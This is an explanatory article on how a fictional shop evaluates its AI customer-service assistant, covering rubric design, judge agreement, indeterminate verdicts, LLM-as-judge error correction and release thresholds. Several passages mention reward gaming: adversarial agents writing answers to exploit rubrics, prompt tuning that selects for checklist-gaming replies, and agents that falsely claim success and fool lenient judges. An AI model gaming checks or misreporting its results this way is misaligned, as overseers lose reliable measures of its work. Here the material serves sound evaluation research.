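The long draft loses the last point because it expresses regret that the kettle disappointed her, when she had said only that she no longer wanted it. The main advantage of a checklist is this breakdown, which shows the team exactly what to change in each draft.

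HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses this form on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote criteria for 5,000 health conversations. There are 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks each one met or not met, so the score is based entirely on pass/fail verdicts.

OpenAI compared the grader with physicians on 34 criteria that many conversations share. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts and found that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. In HealthBench's own analysis, the grader agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1, as the grader, scored 0.709 on a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, where 1 is perfect. *Does the Citation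 Matter?* (2026), which used the physicians' criteria to grade the AI summaries in Google's search results, reported a score of 0.707 from a check in October 2026. OpenAI has also added HealthBench Professional, with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria.

Even a good checklist can miss what is wrong with an answer as a whole. *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes a Polish study of an exam for a public procurement appeals board. An automated grader, using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis, gave three AI-written judgments between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them between 8 and 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

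### How a checklist goes wrong

The shop's list has several faults that are common in much larger ones. One is that its weights are arbitrary. The short draft would win by three points to two if all four criteria counted equally, and by nine to eight if the team raised the weight for opening with the decision from 1 to 3. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses weights of 5, 3 and 1 for critical, major and minor criteria. A simple convention like this reduces argument, but someone still has to decide which criteria are major. When a small change in the weights changes the winner, the team should treat the result as a tie.

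Overlapping criteria change the weights by accident. If a colleague adds "Mentions the manufacturer's guarantee" for another three points, the long draft's lead grows from one point to four, because one sentence now earns points twice.

The first criterion has the opposite problem. It bundles two requirements, so a reply with the right decision but the wrong reason gets none of the five points. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) measured the effect of bundling in HealthBench Professional by splitting bundled criteria and regrading the same responses. Splitting criteria that asked for "at least one of" several things lowered scores on the affected conversations by 8.2 to 15.9 points out of 100. Splitting criteria that asked for "all of" several things raised scores by 18.9 points. Across the whole benchmark, scores changed by only a few points, and six models stayed in the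 same order. Bundling is therefore a bigger problem for a team that needs to reach a fixed score than for one choosing between models. Bundling can also be intentional, since a refused customer may need only one useful option.

Adding points also assumes that each criterion makes sense without the others. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a customer a refund on day 12 and politely explains the guarantee. The reply loses five points but earns the other five, including three for telling her what she can still do, even though she can still get her money back. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes this as false credit. The shop should check the decision first and score only the replies that get it right.

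Omissions in a rubric are harder to spot. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI-written rubric that checked only whether an answer correctly named the capital of France. It gave full marks to an answer that named Paris but placed it in Asia. A poor rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which simple AI-written rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy at choosing the better of two responses from 55.6% to 42.9%.

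Finally, an output can meet every criterion and still be bad. "Refused: day 41, limit 30. Guarantee covers faults." earns all ten of the shop's points, but neither manager would send it. If the team repeatedly adjusts the prompt and keeps the highest-scoring version, it will gradually select for replies like this one, even if the assistant isn't given the checklist.

### Testing the list before using it

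The simplest test is to grade an empty reply. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a set of medical research tasks, requires its judge to mark every criterion "not met" when there is no answer. The shop's list fails this test because an empty reply earns a point for not attributing any complaint to the customer. The team can fix this by turning that criterion into a one-point penalty. The long draft then scores seven out of nine and the short one six.

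Rubric Armor automates a test that FrontierCode's task writers do by hand, in which they try to pass with a bad answer. One AI agent writes a response that meets every criterion but does the task badly, and a second agent, running on the same model, confirms that the defect is serious. A third agent then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of paired responses, the resulting rubrics gave the better response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The figure fell to 72.8% when the system wrote responses without trying to exploit the rubric. The repaired rubrics were still wrong almost a quarter of the time. The shop could use the curt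 refusal above as its first test case.

Rubricon instead tests each criterion on responses from a stronger and a weaker AI model, then subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's. If four of five strong responses meet a criterion and one of three weak ones does, the difference is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47, so the criterion helps to separate them. Rubricon removes criteria with a difference below −0.10 and those that an evasive answer could satisfy. It also looks for missing criteria by having one model write deliberately weak responses and another find their defects. Its rubrics produced rankings that matched those from expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best alternative's rankings did.

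Tkachenko and colleagues also advise leaving out basic criteria that any current model would meet. This is good advice for ranking models, but a shop needs some of those criteria to catch regressions.

A team also shouldn't rely on one AI model's opinion of its rubric. When Dixit and Hosseini had five models look for faults in HealthBench Professional, the share of conversations whose criteria seemed easy to exploit ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%, depending on the model.

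### Which form the shop uses

The shop can use different forms for different checks. Programs first check the decision and any amounts, and reject replies that fail. Support agents then pass or fail the remaining replies on whether each one tells a refused customer what she can still do. The team uses the checklist to find out what to fix, but doesn't use its total to choose between close drafts.

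Comparisons are most useful when the team changes the prompt. The managers can read old and new replies to the same requests, without knowing which is which, and choose the one they would rather send. They compare only replies that have already passed, so the winner is at least acceptable. Comparing two versions on thirty requests takes thirty comparisons, but comparing every pair of five versions would take 300. With five versions, the team would do better to rate each reply on the three-point tone scale first and compare only the best two versions.

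## What to do when competent judges disagree

The shop wants to know whether its support agents apply the criterion for refusals the same way. It gives two experienced agents the same 100 refusals and asks them to decide, without conferring, whether each one tells the customer what they can still do. The table shows invented results.

| | Judge B passes | Judge B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
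| Judge A passes | 55 | 15 | 70 |
| Judge A fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judges agree on 80 replies and disagree on 20. The shop would have reported a pass rate of 70% if only judge A had graded, and 60% if only judge B had.

### How much agreement is enough

Two judges who never read the replies would still agree on many of them. If judge A passed a random 70% and judge B a random 60%, they would both pass 42% of the replies (0.70 × 0.60) and both fail 12% (0.30 × 0.40), so they would agree on 54%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two judges, corrects for this:

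κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Here pₒ is the agreement the team observed and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Chance accounts for 54 percentage points, and the judges achieved 26 of the remaining 46.

It is harder to say whether 0.57 is good enough. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as one common minimum. The judges would have reached that if judge B had passed two more of the replies that judge A passed. A sample of 100 is also too small to distinguish 0.57 from 0.60, since it only narrows kappa to between about 0.4 and 0.7. For *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec reviewed 132 publications on the quality of human labels, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects, and found no clear threshold for good agreement. The interviewees often aimed for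 a high score because outsiders expected one, even when they doubted that it was the best sign of quality.

A team can learn more from its agreement score by comparing it with what experts achieve on similar work. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts independently classified 100 chatbot responses to users who had disagreed with the chatbot. Their agreement on the outcome of the disputed claim, measured by kappa, was 0.54. An automated judge scored 0.52 against one of the experts on a larger sample, which suggests that the outcome is hard for both people and automated judges to classify.

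Kappa also depends on how many replies pass. Suppose the assistant improves, and both judges pass 90 replies, both fail 2, and they split on the other 8, with each judge failing 4 of those. Raw agreement rises to 92%, but kappa falls to 0.29 because two judges who pass nearly everything will often agree by chance. The low kappa is still a fair warning, because the judges agreed on only two of the ten replies that at least one of them failed.

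You can't tell from a kappa of 0.57 whether the judges disagreed because they were careless, because the rule was vague or because they held different values. A high kappa doesn't mean the verdicts are right either. Harvey and colleagues point out that people can all misread the instructions in the same way.

### Why the judges disagreed

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes of disagreement about whether AI outputs are safe. People may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly, the policy's wording may allow several readings, or people may hold different values. The shop sorts its 20 disputed replies in much the same way.

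| Cause | Replies | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | Judge B missed a sentence about the guarantee in two replies. In two others, judge A didn't notice that the item had no guarantee | Correct the verdict, and retrain the judge if it keeps happening |
| Vague rule | 9 | The reply mentions the guarantee, but the rule doesn't say whether it must also tell the customer whom to contact | Rewrite the rule and regrade |
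| Both verdicts reasonable | 7 | The customer describes a hardship, and the judges disagree about whether the reply should mention asking for an exception | Keep both verdicts, and take the question to whoever sets the policy |

To find slips, the team can give each judge the disputed replies again a week or two later, mixed with others and without the first verdicts. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 papers on language technology that found only 56 reporting such a check, and nobody has established how long to wait. A judge who reverses her verdict may have slipped the first time, but she may also find both verdicts reasonable. The team should therefore ask her what she missed, and treat the first verdict as a slip if she can point to a sentence she overlooked.

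Some mistakes come from grading the wrong thing. Oesterling and colleagues studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety. The raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's replies, but some marked a conversation unsafe because of something harmful the user had said. A support agent could fail a reply because she thinks the refusal is harsh, when the question is only whether it tells the customer what to do next. Asking about each quality separately helps prevent this. *How Evals and Prompts Shape Agent Behavior* (Bhateja and Bump, 2026) explains that raters at YouTube Ads judge an advertisement's accuracy, its safety for the brand and the agent's behaviour separately, and give a reason for each verdict.

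For the nine replies with a vague rule, the shop can follow the procedure in *AI Evals*. The judges meet, identify the part of the criterion they disagreed about and propose a rule that would decide the next case. The shop settles on "If the reply mentions a guarantee, it must say whom to contact." Five of the nine replies follow this rule. The team also has to recheck the 80 replies the judges agreed on, because both judges might have passed one that breaks the new rule. In this example, none of those verdicts changes.

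Finding such gaps takes less work before many people start grading. When raters asked Bhateja and Bump how to score unusual cases, the team sometimes found that its own members disagreed. Bhateja and Bump recommend settling these cases and adding them to the rating guide early, because hiring more raters would spread the confusion. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes using about 50 pilot items to repair the guidelines, then treating any remaining disagreement as a sign of real boundary cases. This order is sensible, but the paper's evidence that the repair worked is weak. It reports that five annotators all chose different labels only about 1% of the time, but five people choosing at random among five labels would all differ less than 4% of the time.

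Better wording won't help if the judges lack information. Harvey and colleagues treat missing information as a separate cause of disagreement, which they call impossibility. For example, a judge who can't see the order record can't know whether the item has a guarantee, so the remedy is to show her the record.

The last seven replies went to customers in situations like that of the woman who had been in hospital. Five don't mention asking for an exception. Judge A fails them because the customer could still ask, while judge B passes them because the policy contains no exceptions. Judge A passes the other two, which do mention it, and judge B fails them. The shop could treat this as another vague rule and write a clearer one, but that would mean choosing between compassion and equal treatment. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that this often blurs the line between ambiguity and a conflict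 of values. The person responsible for the returns policy should make the choice, and the team shouldn't let it be made unnoticed in an edit to the rubric.

People may invent reasons for their verdicts afterwards, so their explanations can be unreliable. The team can test an explanation by changing one detail. If judge A says she failed the reply because of the customer's hospital stay, the team can remove any mention of it from the customer's message and see whether she still fails the reply.

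Slips may account for a minority of disagreements in other products too. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged pairs of AI responses. They disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. In samples of these disagreements, errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of cases, and the amount of detail contributed to 38% and 44%. These people chose the response they preferred, so judges with a written criterion should disagree less about style.

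Sorting disputes by cause also takes judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified the same disputes, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The shop should have two people do the sorting, and shouldn't give much weight to the difference between nine replies and seven.

### Reporting the pass rate as a range

Correcting the four slips produces two passes and two fails, and the new rule produces five passes and four fails. The shop adds these to the replies on which the judges already agreed:

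| Verdict | Judges agreed | Settled afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 55 | 7 | 62 |
| Fail | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| Indeterminate | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The pass rate is 62% if all seven indeterminate replies count as fails and 69% if they all count as passes, so the shop reports "62% to 69%, with seven replies indeterminate". The seven replies make no difference if the shop needs a pass rate of 60%, but if it needs 65%, it has to answer the question about hardship first.

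This range describes the uncertainty about how to judge these 100 replies, not the margin of error from sampling. A different 100 could move both ends by almost ten points in either direction. More replies would reduce that sampling error, but the range would stay about as wide if the same share of them remained indeterminate.

### What a forced choice hides

The range may also be too narrow, because the shop found indeterminate replies only where the judges happened to give different verdicts. A judge who could accept either verdict still has to pick one, and if her colleague picks the same one, the reply looks settled. If judges chose between two reasonable verdicts by tossing a coin, they would agree half the time. Besides the seven disputed replies, we would then expect about seven more of the 80 to be indeterminate even though the judges agreed on them.

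Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call a question that allows only one answer a forced choice. The alternative is to have each judge mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which produces a response set. For a pass/fail question, the two are related as follows:

share who would accept a pass = share who chose pass + β × share who chose fail

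Here β is the probability that someone who chose "fail" would also have accepted "pass". If 60% of judges choose "pass" and β is 0.3, then 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 72% would accept a pass. A team that collects only forced choices can't work out β, so a 60% result could mean that anywhere from 60% to 100% of the judges would accept a pass.

Teams usually choose the automated judge whose verdicts match people's most often, but this can select the wrong judge when some people would accept more than one verdict. Suppose ten people grade a reply. Five consider only "fail" reasonable. The other five would accept either verdict but choose "fail" when they have to pick, so the record shows ten fails. One automated judge accepts only "fail" and matches the record every time. Another accepts either verdict half the time, reflecting the split among the people, but then picks "pass", so it matches the record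 only half the time. The team would keep the first judge. But if it wants to know whether at least half of people would accept "pass" for a reply, only the second judge gives the right answer.

To see how much this matters in practice, the researchers tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered qualities such as relevance, fluency and toxicity. They compared the models that different agreement measures would select, then checked how well each one filtered outputs and estimated how common a quality was. Judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. (In an early version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five models on toxicity alone and reported a 34% shortfall.)

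A later draft, with eight models, gives an example from a task on summary fluency. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in that estimate by 28 percentage points. The models also resolved doubtful cases very differently, with β ranging from 0.1 to 0.53 on this task.

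The models in the study rated the items in both ways, but the people gave only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets using a range of values for β. The experiments show that the usual method can choose badly, but not how often it does with real judges. The researchers also assumed that everyone who finds the same verdicts reasonable is equally likely to pick each one, which may not hold in practice.

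Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling judges how to handle doubtful items, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe", or collecting response sets if that isn't possible. A team that already has forced choices can collect both a forced choice and a response set for each item in a small sample. In the draft's experiments, about 100 such items worked almost as well as complete response sets.

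The shop could add the option "either verdict is reasonable" to its grading form. Judges might use it to avoid difficult decisions, so anyone who selects it should have to write one sentence arguing for a pass and one arguing for a fail. The shop can then have the judges regrade some of the 80 replies they agreed on. It could have several AI models grade all 80 and start with the replies on which the models differ. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people.

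### When two experts should agree

Anthropic's rule that two experts should independently reach the same verdict suits regression tests and any check that can block a change automatically, because an engineer who sees a failure needs to be sure that something broke. In the shop, the rule suits checks on the refund decision, the refund amount and statements about legal rights.

Agreement between two experts on one reply is weak evidence that a task is clear. Even if one expert in five would fail the reply, two experts chosen at random will agree on it 68% of the time.

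Other researchers treat disagreement as information. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) proposes training a model to predict each annotator's label separately instead of the majority's. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests removing disagreement that comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and keeping it when the task requires people to draw on their own beliefs and experience. In the shop, judging tone and hardship is the second kind of task. Anthropic's guide accepts that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive, and advises frequent checks against expert judgement for such work.

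Deleting every disputed item to satisfy the two-expert rule would remove six real failures, the nine replies that exposed a gap in the shop's rule and all seven hardship cases. The experts would agree on all 80 remaining replies, and the pass rate would be 69%. But if the assistant started treating customers in hardship badly, the test wouldn't detect it.

Deleting the responses that judges disagree on can also remove most of the data and make an automated judge look better. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each chatbot response, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the responses. On a simplified two-category scale, the automated judge's agreement with the most common human rating was 0.80 where three or four people agreed and 0.755 where two did.

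It can still make sense to leave some items out of a score. Zhang and colleagues found that automated judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, and so unfairly penalise systems that ask for clarification or refuse an unsafe request. They propose removing items that divide people from tests that use automated judges to compare systems. The shop can do the same, but keep the removed items in a separate set, report how many there are, and read the assistant's replies to them after each change.

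### Settling the disputes that remain

A majority vote corrects most occasional mistakes. If three judges each misread 5% of replies independently, the majority will be wrong on fewer than 1%. But *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement, distinguishes random variation, such as these misreadings, from systematic variation, such as lasting differences between people or groups. Voting doesn't remove the systematic kind. If 60% of the shop's staff would pass a particular hardship reply, a panel of three will pass it about 65% of the time, and the next panel could easily reverse the verdict.

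When one expert settles a disagreement, the team gets a verdict it can reuse. *AI Evals* recommends this for cases that still divide the judges after they have revised the rubric and regraded, and says the expert should record the reason. The shop should state that reason as a rule and apply it to all seven hardship replies. If replies should mention a possible exception, two of the seven pass and the overall rate is 64%. If they shouldn't, five pass and the rate is 67%. Knowing that one question decides all seven replies therefore narrows the range from 62–69% to 64–67%, even before the expert answers it.

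The shop should also keep the original verdicts, because an expert's decision can hide a problem with the policy. In the conversations that Oesterling and colleagues studied, experts labeled a reply safe if the chatbot changed the subject after a harmful remark. Some raters objected that changing the subject tacitly accepted the remark. The researchers think the objection has merit, because the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough.

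When judges disagree because they represent people with different needs, it makes sense to use a separate standard for each group. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that different groups of annotators disagree widely about individual items, and that rankings of a few systems may not show this disagreement. The shop's trade customers and first-time buyers might both prefer the new prompt overall, yet object to different replies. Pooling their verdicts would show which prompt is better, but not which replies need fixing for each group.

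Before creating two standards, the team should check that judges within each group agree with each other more than they agree with the other group. If they don't, splitting them only produces two smaller samples. Age or education is a poor basis for splitting. Oesterling and colleagues found that college-educated raters considered a reply suggesting tea for a cough unsafe, while raters with less formal education accepted it, but they warn against using such patterns to predict an individual's opinion. The shop already knows which customers have trade accounts, and this helps it determine what a reply needs to contain.

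Separate standards should apply to the wording of a reply, but not to whether private customers get a refund. Two private customers in the same position at day 41 should get the same decision, whoever judges the letters.

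## From individual judgements to a release decision

Two support agents can grade 100 refusals in an afternoon, but the fictional shop wants to check 1,000 before it releases a new version of its assistant, and again after every change. An automated judge can check whether each of those refusals includes what the customer can still do, provided the team knows how often the judge is wrong.

### Handing one criterion to an automated judge

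The team first needs labelled examples, which are replies that a trusted person has passed or failed. *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 for each type of failure, divided into three sets. The shop labels 200, half of them failures. It has to search for the failures, because the team has since improved the assistant's prompt and most refusals now pass.

| Set | Replies | What the team does with them |
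|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | Copies some into the judge's instructions as examples |
| Development | 80 | Compares the judge's verdicts with the labels and revises the instructions |
| Test | 80 | Checks the judge once, after the last revision |

Every revision fits the instructions more closely to the development set. After many rounds, the judge may do well on those 80 replies and badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. The test set reveals this only if it hasn't influenced any revision. If the team changes the judge after seeing the test results, it needs a new test set.

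Each judge should look for one type of failure. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch too many types. Rao and Callison-Burch also make a separate request to the model for each criterion, so that a reply's charm, for example, is less likely to affect the verdict on its accuracy. The shop's judge receives the customer's message, the order record and the reply, but not the rest of the trace, because irrelevant material can make its verdicts worse. Anthropic suggests letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information, which is different from finding a reply indeterminate.

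When the judge and the labels disagree, someone should read a few of the replies before rewording the instructions. The label may be wrong, or the judge may not have had the order record.

On the shop's test set, the judge catches 32 of the 40 failures (80%) and passes 38 of the 40 good replies (95%). The team should report both rates, because a useless judge can still have high accuracy. If 8% of replies fail, a judge that passed everything would be 92% accurate and catch no failures. Describing the rates in plain words also helps, because *AI Evals* uses "true positive" for a failure that the judge catches, while some researchers use it for a good output that the judge passes.

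### How consistent and how lenient judges are

Good automated judges, like HealthBench's, can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that design software specifications, two people independently decided whether responses met 852 criteria and agreed on 763, or about 90%. A single automated judge agreed with a human reviewer 89.9% of the time.

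But verdicts vary between runs, and for some judges more than others. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges each graded 52 AI-written scientific papers four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the papers, compared with 57.7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent on individual rubric items, but a paper had to satisfy every item to pass, so a single changed verdict could change the result. The researchers suggest that Claude's verdicts more often changed on items that decided whether a paper passed, while GPT-6 Astra's more often changed on papers that were failing anyway. A shop that requires replies to pass every check should therefore measure how consistent the final result is, as well as each check.

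Verdicts are less stable when the responses are close in quality. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small, older models repeated each of 29 such comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common one, and in 28% of the comparisons more than a fifth did. A majority vote needed an average of 11 runs to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, so a team should keep the judge's instructions the same when comparing two versions of its product.

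*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern with Jev, a classifier that estimates the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Over five runs on students' chemistry answers, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and each of these had an average probability between 40% and 60%. The shop could run its judge three times on each reply and send any with split verdicts to a person.

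Random variation matters less in an average than in a single judgement. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had a judge grade 200 items per task ten times. The averages were precise enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but the remaining uncertainty was about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

Repeating a judgement reduces random variation but not bias, and the most common bias is leniency. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. The judges wrongly accepted three failures for every success they wrongly rejected, and even the strongest wrongly accepted about two. They relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so a failed attempt that ended by claiming success often passed. In the shop, a judge might pass a refusal that begins "Here are your options"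 and then lists none.

*Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 paper that shares its title with the survey on disagreement, calls this agreeableness bias. It found that ordinary voting among several models doesn't remove the bias, because the models tend to be lenient about the same outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measures how strongly judges' errors are correlated and how much a panel improves on one judge.

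A team still can't assume its own judge is lenient. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses, but ChatGPT did not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) also found that most of the models it tested favoured longer responses, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured shorter ones. Models didn't consistently prefer responses from their own family. *AI Evals* therefore says it is usually fine to use the same model for the assistant and its judge, as long as both rates are good on the test set.

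### Correcting the judge's count

The shop now runs its judge on 1,000 new refusals, and it flags 110. The failure rate isn't simply 11%, because the judge misses some failures and flags some good replies. If f is the true failure rate, the judge should flag 80% of the failures and 5% of the rest:

share flagged = 0.80 × f + 0.05 × (1 − f)

Setting the share flagged to 0.11 and solving for f gives:

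f = (0.11 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.06 ÷ 0.75 = 8%

The estimate implies these counts:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply fails | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Reply is good | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The judge passes 95% of good replies, but 46 of its 110 flags are still false alarms because there are so many good replies that 5% of them is a large number.

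Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to automated judges. With the shop's two rates, the raw count overstates the number of failures when fewer than 20% of replies fail and understates it when more do. If 40% failed, the judge would flag only 35% of all replies. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a team should use the measured miss rate to correct its quality figures, not just report it beside them.

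The correction works only if the human labels are right and the judge does better than chance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that people have already settled any disagreements about the labels, so the shop leaves indeterminate replies out of the test set.

The hardest assumption to check is that the judge's two rates are the same for the 1,000 replies as for the test set. The two sets can have different proportions of failures, as they do here (half the test set failed), but the test set's failures must be typical of those in the 1,000 replies. If the team searched for failures and found mostly blatant ones, the judge probably catches fewer than 80% of ordinary ones.

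Even if all this holds, the two rates are estimates from 40 replies each. The corrected result is especially sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If that is really 2%, the failure rate is 11.5%; if it is 10%, the failure rate is only 1.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate, which in the shop's terms is:

variance = [s(1 − s)/n + f² × c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − f)² × a(1 − a)/m₂] ÷ (c − a)²

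Here s is the share of the n replies that were flagged, c is the share of failures caught and a is the false-alarm rate. The test set contains m₁ failures and m₂ good replies. The three terms in the brackets represent the uncertainty from the 1,000 replies, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. In the shop's case, the false-alarm term accounts for almost 90% of the total. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to about 15%.

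Labelling more good replies would narrow that interval, while running the judge on more replies would barely change it. If the test set had 400 good replies instead of 40 and the two rates stayed the same, the interval would be about 4% to 12%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

To measure this failure only once, the shop would do better to have people label replies and count the failures without the judge. If they labelled 440 randomly chosen replies and found failures in 8%, the interval would be roughly 5.5% to 10.5%, which is narrower than the judge's interval for the same number of labels. The judge becomes worthwhile if the team can reuse its two rates many times, or wants it to find failures among thousands of replies that nobody will read.

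### When a judge's error rates change

Reusing the judge's measured error rates is risky when the team changes the assistant. Suppose the old and new versions both fail 8% of the time, but the new one writes warmer replies and the judge catches only 60% of its failures. The judge will flag 9.4% of the new replies, and correcting that figure with the old rates gives 5.9%. The new version appears to have improved by about two points, although only the judge's error rate has changed.

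*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses exam questions with known answers to show that an LLM judge can rank two models in the wrong order, and that correcting its verdicts can make the error larger. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

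The judge, Mistral Large, had been much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any error. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, compared with 0.75 for the shop's judge. When Fiedler estimated the error rates separately for each model, the corrected difference could have been anything from 63 points in Qwen's favour to 53 in Gemma's.

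A method called PPI++ did better. It makes an estimate from the human verdicts on a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts it according to how the judge's results on the full set differ from those on the sample. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mainly on the human verdicts. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 14.9 points. For cases like this, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method with the most favourable result.

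For each new version, the shop should have people label a fresh sample of replies and check whether the judge's two rates have changed. It should publish those rates with the corrected result. This check may miss a moderate change if the sample is small. On the maths questions, Fiedler found that sharing error rates gave a false winner even though the rates looked similar.

### Deciding which failures block a release

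Before it sees the results, the fictional shop writes down which failures are serious enough to block a release and which are minor enough to tolerate until the next version.

| Failure | Effect on release | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The decision contradicts the returns policy | Blocks | None in the test |
| The reply promises a refund that the shop hasn't issued | Blocks | None in the test |
| A statement about legal rights is false | Blocks | None in the test |
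| The reply doesn't tell a refused customer what they can still do | Tolerable | At least 85% of replies pass both tolerable checks |
| A manager would edit the tone before sending the reply | Tolerable | As above |

Grading can't determine the 85% figure, which depends on the consequences of releasing the assistant or holding it back. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 refusals a month and 8% of them leave out the customer's options. If all 80 customers write back, answering them at five minutes each would take the shop less than seven hours. Writing all 1,000 refusals by hand at three minutes each would take 50 hours, so the shop has good reason to release the assistant and keep working on the problem. An invented promise is different, because the shop must either pay a refund it doesn't owe or break the promise.

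The same reasoning determines how strict a judge should be. A stricter judge usually catches more failures but also raises more false alarms. A team might tolerate missing one failure in five when the consequence is a second email. To catch invented promises, it should accept many more false alarms or have a program compare every reply with the payment system.

Anthropic lists three ways to combine checks: require an output to pass all of them, require a weighted score above a threshold, or mix the two. *AI Evals* prefers the pass-all rate, which is the share of outputs that pass every check. It also suggests reporting separate pass-all rates for blocking and tolerable failures, and keeping the result of each check so that the team can see which checks are lowering the rate. A weighted score could rise from 3.2 to 3.7 without anyone knowing what had improved for users. Anthropic recommends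 partial credit, since an agent that verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps engineers see progress, but the shop shouldn't let it decide a release, because the customer still doesn't have her money.

The share of replies that pass every check depends on how many checks there are. If each of ten unrelated checks passes 98% of replies, about 82% of replies will pass all ten. Requiring 85% would then be demanding, though it might be too lenient if there were only two checks.

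Finding no invented promises in the test also doesn't rule them out after release. Suppose people read 200 replies and find none. If the true rate were 1.5%, the chance of this would be 0.985²⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would mean 15 false promises in a month of 1,000 refusals. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the shop would need about 3,000 replies with no invented promises. If an automated judge that catches 80% of invented promises had read the 200 replies, the limit would be about 1.9%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 80%.

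The shop also treats the two kinds of failure differently here. For tolerable failures, it compares its best estimate with the bar, because being off by a few points would do little harm. For blocking failures, it considers whether it could accept as many as the upper limit.

### Comparing two versions on the same requests

The team has written a new prompt and wants to know whether it is better than the old one. It runs both prompts on the same 200 requests, and people grade all 400 replies without knowing which prompt produced each one. The pass-all rate rises from 80% to 87%. No reply has a blocking failure.

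| | New version passes | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
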